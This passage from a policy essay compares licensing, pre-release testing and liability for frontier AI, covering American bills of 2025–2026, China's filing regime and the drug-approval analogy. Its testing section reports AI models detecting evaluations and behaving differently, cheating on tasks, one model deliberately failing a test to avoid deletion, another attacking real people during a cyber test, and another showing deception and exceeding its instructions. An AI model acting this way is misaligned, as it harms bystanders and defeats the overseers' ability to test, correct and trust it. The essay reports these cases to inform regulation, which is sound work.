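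In Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis, developers left to themselves skip some trials that a regulator would require. When they do run a trial, they include too many users, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Voluntary staged release also protects the public only while the developer can still end the trial. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore need to learn what it can by first offering access through its own servers, because publication is the one stage it cannot reverse.

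## What would a frontier AI licence require?

A licensing law has to specify whether it licenses the company, a training run, a finished model or a particular use of a model. Early proposals for AI differed on this.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to issue and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, both on the subcommittee, published a short framework that combined the two ideas. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The conditions mostly concerned the company's practices, such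 as testing models before release and reporting incidents, so this was close to licensing the company. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed a licence for releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly for developing one. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, turned this into a full scheme of approval regulation. The largest projects would need approval before a big training run and again before release.

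If a licence is required before training, the regulator has no model to test and can judge only the developer's plans, its security and how its earlier models behaved. If it is required before release, the regulator can test the model, but the company may already have been using it internally for months, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage at that stage. An American nuclear company can similarly apply for a permit to build a reactor and then for a licence to run it.

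### The American proposals of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new bill in September 2025 that would make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangerous behaviour, and developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a covered model, but the model would not have to pass the tests. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

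OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI, which had asked for licensing three years earlier, now proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine every frontier model before release but have no power to block one (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In an essay that compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, he wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less definite. It lists several ways to block or deter dangerous models and suggests that governments could start with a lighter one.

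A week after Hugging Face announced the attack, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House, which would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced the same day, would give the Homeland Security Department a similar power and require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a Senate bill from the same month, would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release. But the developer could release the model without the agency's approval and without fixing what it found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

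In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to members of Congress. The bill would let a federal judge stop a model only if there were an imminent catastrophic threat. Nine days earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had released principles that called for federal standards and continuous testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the principles left enforcement for later negotiation.

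### Which models the law covers

The United States requires approval for every new drug, however harmless it looks, so nobody has to judge its danger first. The AI proposals instead try to exempt weak models, and most do so by setting a threshold of computing power. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, and 10²⁵ in both of Anthropic's texts. Anthropic's framework also covers only companies with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it exempts small companies however powerful their models are.

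The FRONTIER Act applies its basic reporting duties to any developer above the computing threshold. Only companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are roughly five such companies.

Anthropic warns that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If it halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

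Warner's bill instead defines its scope by ability, covering models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This matches the danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the bill's testing requirement applies to it.

A licensing law also has to define when an updated model needs a new decision. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. American regulators approved it in 2017 as a variation on a design they had first certified in 1967, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The FRONTIER Act leaves the detailed criteria to regulators, but gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

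### Who tests, and who pays the tester

Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, but they need a regulator's permission to start them, and the regulator then examines the data. Aircraft makers have more freedom because the Federal Aviation Administration lets their own employees do much of the certification work. Congress tightened this arrangement after the 737 MAX crashes.

Anthropic's framework would have developers test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each major release, and a wider risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would review the latest risk report, with access to the unredacted version and to the developer's most capable models. Because the review is tied to the risk report rather than to each release, a developer could release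 a new model before any outsider had assessed it.

The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators rather than models. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods could establish whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. But nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The Act would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence to keep evaluators careful.

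Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would at least forbid payment that depends on the result. In its June framework, Anthropic had recognised the danger of "evaluator shopping" and proposed that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government could do the job itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

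### How safe is safe enough?

Aircraft designs must meet detailed technical standards, and nuclear plants must give the public "adequate protection" regardless of cost. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would similarly judge whether an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

The earlier model, with a 5% chance of causing a $500 billion loss, would fail because its expected harm of $25 billion exceeds its expected benefit of $9.5 billion. If safeguards cut the chance of disaster to 1%, the expected harm would fall to $5 billion and the expected benefit would rise to $9.9 billion, so the model would pass. A developer could still choose the riskiest design that passes, which is the weakness Guerreiro and colleagues found in approval alone. The rule also requires an estimate of the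 probability of disaster, which current tests may not be able to provide.

If a model failed this standard, the evaluator would recommend corrections and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The Secretary of Commerce could keep the model off the market only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm above the thresholds in California's S.B. 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage).

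It is unclear whether that test would cover Heron. The attack on the hospitals killed one patient, far below the threshold. But the test concerns future harm, and a model that can break into one hospital group might help somebody disable many. Larkspur's memo would be the best evidence for that, if the Secretary had it. The wording slightly strengthens the case for covering Heron, because the risk must be present, not the disaster. A court could still decide that a small chance of a disaster at some unknown date is not "imminent".

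### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Under a true licence, the developer has to wait if the regulator says nothing. Legislators can set different defaults at different stages, as they have in American drug law. If regulators don't object within 30 days, a company may begin testing a new drug on people. But it can't sell the drug without approval, even if the regulators miss their usual 10-month target for a standard application.

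OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation missed the review deadline. As Khan says, such a requirement binds developers only as far as the agency can keep up. If an agency could review 8 models a year and developers finished 20, OpenAI's rule would allow 12 to be released unexamined, while a drug-style rule would hold those 12 back, though most would probably be safe. Releasing an unexamined model is the smaller mistake if the developer can still withdraw it, but waiting is the smaller mistake if the developer is about to publish the weights.

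Every other American proposal from these two years also allows a model's release unless someone acts to stop it. They differ in who would have to act and how quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, which the Secretary could renew only with a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

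Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could then suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The threatened harm would have to pass the same thresholds and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

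There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can withhold permission can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had already lost access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June under an export-control order. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino and responds that some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz also notes that the workplace-safety law Cimino cited as a comparison already lets a court issue a temporary order without notice to the company.

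The October draft differs greatly from Amodei's essay, in which a model that failed to meet high standards would not be released. It differs less from the June framework, which included court action among its options. But the framework also included an option much closer to licensing, in which an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. That option puts the burden on the developer, at least after its first failure, whereas the draft would require the government to prove its case each time.

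Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's limits on state law. Hashim reports that these limits would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Cimino says the draft would preserve liability under state common law.

### Withdrawing permission

American regulators normally have to offer a drug company a hearing before they withdraw approval, though the health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard. Aviation and nuclear regulators can also order an immediate halt. In these industries, regulators have already judged the product safe before they use their emergency powers, whereas under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft, an emergency order would be the government's first decision about the model.

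The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so an order could have applied to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. By default, an order would also cover versions anyone made by modifying the model's weights. This would help against a developer that tries to avoid an order by renaming a model after some extra training, but it would not recover copies held by strangers.

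Penalties have to be large enough that a developer would rather comply than pay them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum penalty of $1 million a day is about half a percent of that. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day for each violation, or about 5%. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, and the prospect of prosecution would probably worry executives more than the fine.

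The table compares the main proposals by what could stop a release and what would happen if officials did nothing.

| Proposal | What could stop a release | If officials do nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Lack of approval | Developer must wait | Licence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Developer's refusal to take part in testing | Participating developer may release | Compulsory test |
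| OpenAI's plan (June 2026) | Nothing, once the evaluation is finished or the deadline has passed | Developer may release after the deadline | Compulsory test |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Agency or court, depending on the option chosen | Developer may release | Test with optional blocking power |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Order from the Secretary of Commerce | Developer may release | Test with emergency stop |
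| Secure AI Act (July 2026) | Nothing, after 21 days' access | Developer may release | Compulsory access |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Order from a federal judge | Developer may release | Test with a power to sue |

So none of the American proposals from 2025 and 2026 in the table is a true licence.

### China's filing system

China already has something close to prior approval for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Chinese term means "filing", not "licence", but providers generally wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept the filing before they launch.

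The provider first assesses its own model, or hires somebody to do it, and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there and in Beijing review the file and may test the model with their own questions. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. Products that connect to a model that has already completed it can use a simpler local registration instead.

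A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that providers have to check for, in five groups. The first group covers political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit is a sensible precaution against a model that passes by refusing everything.

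The standard mentions self-replication and help with biological weapons only as longer-term concerns, without a pass mark for either. The filing duty also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. China's experience is good evidence that officials can review hundreds of AI services before launch without halting the industry. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because the main test allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one correct answer about making a biological weapon could cause a disaster.

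## Can a regulator tell a safe model from a dangerous one before release?

A regulator that had to rule on catastrophic risk could mistakenly approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. Making the test stricter usually makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly fails a tenth of the safe ones. The regulator therefore approves 2 dangerous models and refuses 27, of which 19 are safe. Because dangerous models are rare, about 70% of the refusals are mistakes even though the test is fairly accurate. Suppose a stricter pass mark catches one more dangerous model but doubles the number of safe models refused, from 19 to 38. If each safe model is worth $10 billion and each dangerous one would cost $500 billion, as in the earlier example, the public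 gives up $190 billion to avoid $500 billion in harm. If a dangerous model would cost only $100 billion, the stricter mark does more harm than good.

Regulators have reason to worry more about approving a dangerous model than about blocking a safe one. When an approved drug kills people, for example, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. A patient who dies while a useful drug is under review may never have heard of it, so few people blame the agency. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the American official who refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects. Officials rarely get such honours for approving a good drug quickly. Developers have the opposite incentive, because they lose all the profit from a model they can't release, while most of the harm from a dangerous one falls on other people.

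Courts also make both kinds of error. Hindsight can make an unlikely accident look predictable. Excessive caution is about as hard to see under liability as under licensing, because no court hears about the safe models that developers held back for fear of lawsuits.

### What makes drug approval work

In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug, though it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

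A drug regulator reviews a well-defined product, a particular compound at a particular dose. The company has to say which illness the drug treats. It can then give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. Officials judge those results against a standard they have developed over decades of decisions.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude for four reasons that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

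The product is hard to define because a developer can run the same model with different safeguards, tools and instructions, and can change any of them after approval.

There may be no way to estimate the probability that a model will cause harm, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A trial with a few thousand patients can show roughly how often a drug damages the liver, but no comparable trial could show how often a model would help somebody start a pandemic.

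A trial of a model that can break into computers may also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a drug trial mostly endangers patients who agreed to take part.

One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product, so the regulator has to decide whose conduct to license.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, but suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. The history of drug regulation gives this some support, because Congress required proof of safety 24 years before it added proof of effectiveness. But learning from mistakes is safer when someone can recall the product, which isn't possible once a model's weights have been published. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the remaining 234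 gallons of a poisonous medicine.

Liability handles the problem of definition better than licensing does, because a court examines the version that did the harm and how somebody used it, so nobody has to describe the product in advance. It is less help with deep uncertainty. Whether Larkspur took reasonable care with Heron depends partly on how likely an attack on a hospital looked at the time, and a court may be no better than a regulator at estimating that. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer that question, but the developer still has to estimate the risk when it decides how careful to be.

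### A test for a product with no fixed use

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the technology and government institutions needed for AI licensing exist. The first difficulty it identifies is that a good test imitates real use. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how cars usually crash, but they can't design an equivalent test for a model whose uses nobody can list.

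A regulator could test only for a few catastrophic abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, whatever the model's purpose. Most of the recent American proposals take roughly this approach. It makes testing manageable, but a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to test for. Liability is not limited to dangers identified in advance, because a court can hear a claim over any harm that the law recognises.

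The second difficulty is updates. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, including 221 in 2023. It has begun to let makers agree a plan for limited changes in advance, so that they don't need a new approval for each one. Guha and colleagues expect other agencies to learn from this but doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models. A device that looks for tumours in X-rays has one job, so the plan can specify how well it must do that job after an update. A plan for Heron could require its score on a hacking test not to rise, but that test would not detect a new ability in biology.

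A licence may also address the wrong part of the problem. In 2023, students used chatbots to find pathogens that might cause a pandemic and ways to make them. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave much the same information, and they suggest that tighter control of laboratories and their suppliers might do more good. Their comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but laboratory controls still matter because even someone with very good advice can't grow a virus without equipment.

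### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Some of the best evidence on this comes from a developer. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes real conversations with an old model, removes the last answer, has the new model answer instead and counts how often it misbehaves. After release, OpenAI checks this prediction against the new model's behaviour with real users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

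The method's typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so it would estimate a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as about 7 or 15. Occasional errors were roughly ten times larger. This is a good result for common faults, and a regulator could use the method to compare a new model with the last one. Outsiders can do some of this work too, but less accurately. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when public conversations replaced OpenAI's private ones.

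The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of including it, but if people had 100 million conversations a day with the model, it would happen about ten times a day. A licence meant to prevent catastrophes has to deal with failures this rare, so testers also need to create dangerous situations on purpose.

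Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the important question is whether the suspicion changes its behaviour.

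The evidence so far is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use when they met a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

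In a small experiment that peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% when an added sentence said that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. A regulator that takes test scores at face value will refuse some safe models if Hsu and Arnesen's result is typical. If peralice's is typical, the regulator will make the more worrying mistake of approving some dangerous ones. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate to correct for the effect.

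Even plainly bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

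XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected the test. A licensing authority would have to judge which explanation was right before it approved them.

Tests of ability are easier to interpret than tests of behaviour, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a well-protected test network can probably break into others like it. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may fail on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. After release, users may also find better ways to draw out an ability than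 testers did.

In a negligence case, a court would not have to predict whether a model is safe, but it would have to decide whether the developer was right to trust its tests. The experts who disagree before release would probably disagree again at the trial. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), courts and agencies often lack mature standards for this kind of statistical evidence. A developer could also offer a clean test result as proof that it took care, even if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. These weaknesses therefore undermine negligence nearly as much as licensing, and strict liability much less.

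### Staff and time

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is about 15 a year, enough to cover three from each of five developers. A licensing authority with similar capacity might keep up with major releases, but not with every update. Its job would also be harder than AISI's, because AISI can publish uncertain findings, while a licensing authority has to approve or reject each model and may have to defend that decision in court.

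Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government could easily hire, train and keep enough technical staff. They also argue that a single new agency would either lack existing agencies' knowledge of fields such as medicine and finance or duplicate it. More staff would not remove the time pressure. The FDA's median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard drugs in 2018, and some researchers think this was partly because the agency accepted weaker evidence. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A ten-month review of either model would have ended long after OpenAI hoped to replace it.

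Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the same research, favors incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a much larger agency. Courts need even less capacity, but a case about one model may take years, and developers will have released many more before the verdict.

### When tests have stopped a release

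Tests have sometimes been convincing enough to change a developer's plans. *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to do more safety testing. OpenAI released the model the following month.

After internal tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after strengthening protections against misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself. The tests led OpenAI to set conditions on release, as a licensing authority might have done.

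OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the model at all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in several fields, so shelving it probably cost the company a good deal of money.

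This is evidence that pre-release tests can find reasons to refuse a model. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do the same, because OpenAI had built the model, could test it for as long as it liked and didn't have to justify its decision to anyone. It also doesn't show that the decision was right. If a model is never released, no one finds out whether it would have been safe, just as no one finds out how many patients a refused drug would have saved.

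Developers also disagree about when to stop. In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public and had reasons to avoid a delay. A common standard would at least stop a cautious company from losing customers to a less cautious one.

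### Who would gain from a licence?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue that licensing would fail to control dangerous models and would strengthen the largest companies. Malicious developers could ignore the law. A government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but it would have to monitor more of them as training became cheaper. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, could be trained for less than $1 million. They think that requiring a licence for models above a computing threshold would help for a few years at most.

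A few years could be useful if governments spent them protecting hospitals and power grids. But no American licence could directly control a developer abroad. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) similarly distinguishes regulating how people use AI within a country, which is broadly feasible, from regulating development at the global frontier, where the traditional methods are weaker.

Cheap and foreign models are also a problem for liability. A developer that spends $1 million on training probably could not pay for the damage from a serious accident, and an American court may have no practical way to collect from a company overseas.

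Kapoor and Narayanan's second objection is that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of products would then share the same security flaws, and those companies would have great influence over what people read and say. They could also dismiss critics as outsiders who lack the expertise to take part in policy. This objection is in tension with the claim that licensing is unenforceable, because a law that competitors can ignore does not shut them out. Both could still be true, since a law-abiding start-up might give up while a criminal group carried on.

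Drug approval is expensive. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new product to market, though that includes research as well as regulation. An AI review would probably cost far less. The $5 million review in the earlier example equals about 39 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, but six months of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million a year. A delay of several months could hurt the start-up more than the fee would.

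Exempting small firms, as several American proposals do, would remove most of this burden. But as training gets cheaper, a growing share of dangerous models could escape review. Liability is also a light burden on companies with few assets. But if developers have to carry insurance or keep lawyers ready for large claims, liability favours established companies too.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, objects to putting a central regulator in charge of frontier AI. Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies would certify developers under government supervision. The political argument against a single agency is strong because AI affects so many established interests. Lawyers and doctors might press the agency to hold back models that could do their work, and large developers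 might press it to hold back their competitors. The agency could then be too strict with some models and too lenient with others, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Independent evaluators would spread this power among several bodies. Assigning them at random, as Anthropic suggested in June, would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But evaluators would still depend on the industry, because there are so few large developers that each evaluator would assess the same ones repeatedly and might hope to work for one later. Courts are less exposed to such pressure, as Posner argued, but richer parties can still hire better lawyers and more persuasive experts.

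A safety case could reduce both the regulator's ignorance and the advantage of established companies. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The developer has to explain why its evidence is enough and the regulator looks for gaps, so the regulator does not have to design every test. A newcomer with an unusual design can make its own argument instead of meeting a standard written around its competitors' products.

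Larkspur could not argue that Heron was unable to break into a hospital, because the company's own testers had found that it could. It might argue instead that only vetted security firms could use the model and that monitoring would catch an intruder who stole a password. The regulator could then test the monitoring by trying to steal a password itself.

A safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A regulator short of experts could make the same mistake with an AI developer's safety case. Even then, the document would record what the developer had claimed before release, and a court could compare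 those claims with the testers' memo.

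## What liability rules have been proposed for frontier AI?

For now, an American court comparing Larkspur's claims with its testers' memo would apply ordinary state tort law, which judges developed for other dangers. In 2024 Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote a primer on that law for RAND, a research organisation. They concluded that developers who neglect the industry's best safety practices run a serious risk of liability, but that courts in different states might treat misuse by criminals very differently.

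### What existing law would do

In a negligence case, industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time. A court could likewise find that AI developers as a group test too little. But the claimant still has to name the missing precaution and show that it would have prevented the harm.

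Product liability claims mostly concern a design or a warning. Many states expect a claimant who challenges a design to describe a safer one that the maker could reasonably have used. That would be difficult with Heron, because a version that couldn't find weaknesses in software would be no use to the people who repair them. The main change since the primer is the 2025 ruling in the Setzer family's case against Character.AI, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The ruling is a weak precedent because the case settled, so no appeals court will review it.

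A third route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts mainly ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it stays highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. In a leading 1990 case, Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law could therefore deal with it. An AI developer could likewise argue that better safeguards would have prevented an accident, though the argument is weaker if no known safeguard works reliably. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the danger to outsiders.

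When a criminal uses the model, the developer can argue that the crime, not the release, caused the harm. Courts once accepted this argument readily. Many now ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime, the crime is usually no excuse. Courts still disagree even about simple cases, such as whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car is liable when a thief crashes it. Larkspur's memo would help the patient's family because it shows that the company foresaw the danger. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse.

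An AI agent may cause harm without a criminal directing it, for example by breaking into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish an innocent task. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is hard to say who intended such a break-in. If the user couldn't have foreseen it and the developer took reasonable care, the victim may have nobody to sue.

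Despite these gaps, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Most of the proposals below are instead based on the view that liability is the right tool but the current rules are too weak.

### Weil's case for liability

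In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability suits many of the most pressing AI risks better than safety rules or prior approval, partly because it doesn't require people to agree on how large those risks are. Legislators can't sensibly write a safety rule until enough of them agree on how serious the danger is and how much is worth spending to reduce it. An approval authority has to decide which risks are acceptable. But people who disagree completely about AI can still agree that a company should pay for harm it has caused. If the sceptics are right and AI causes little harm, developers will pay little.

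This avoids the problem of public disagreement, but under liability the developer still has to estimate the risk before release. The optimistic developer in the earlier example could have paid for all the harm and still skipped a worthwhile test.

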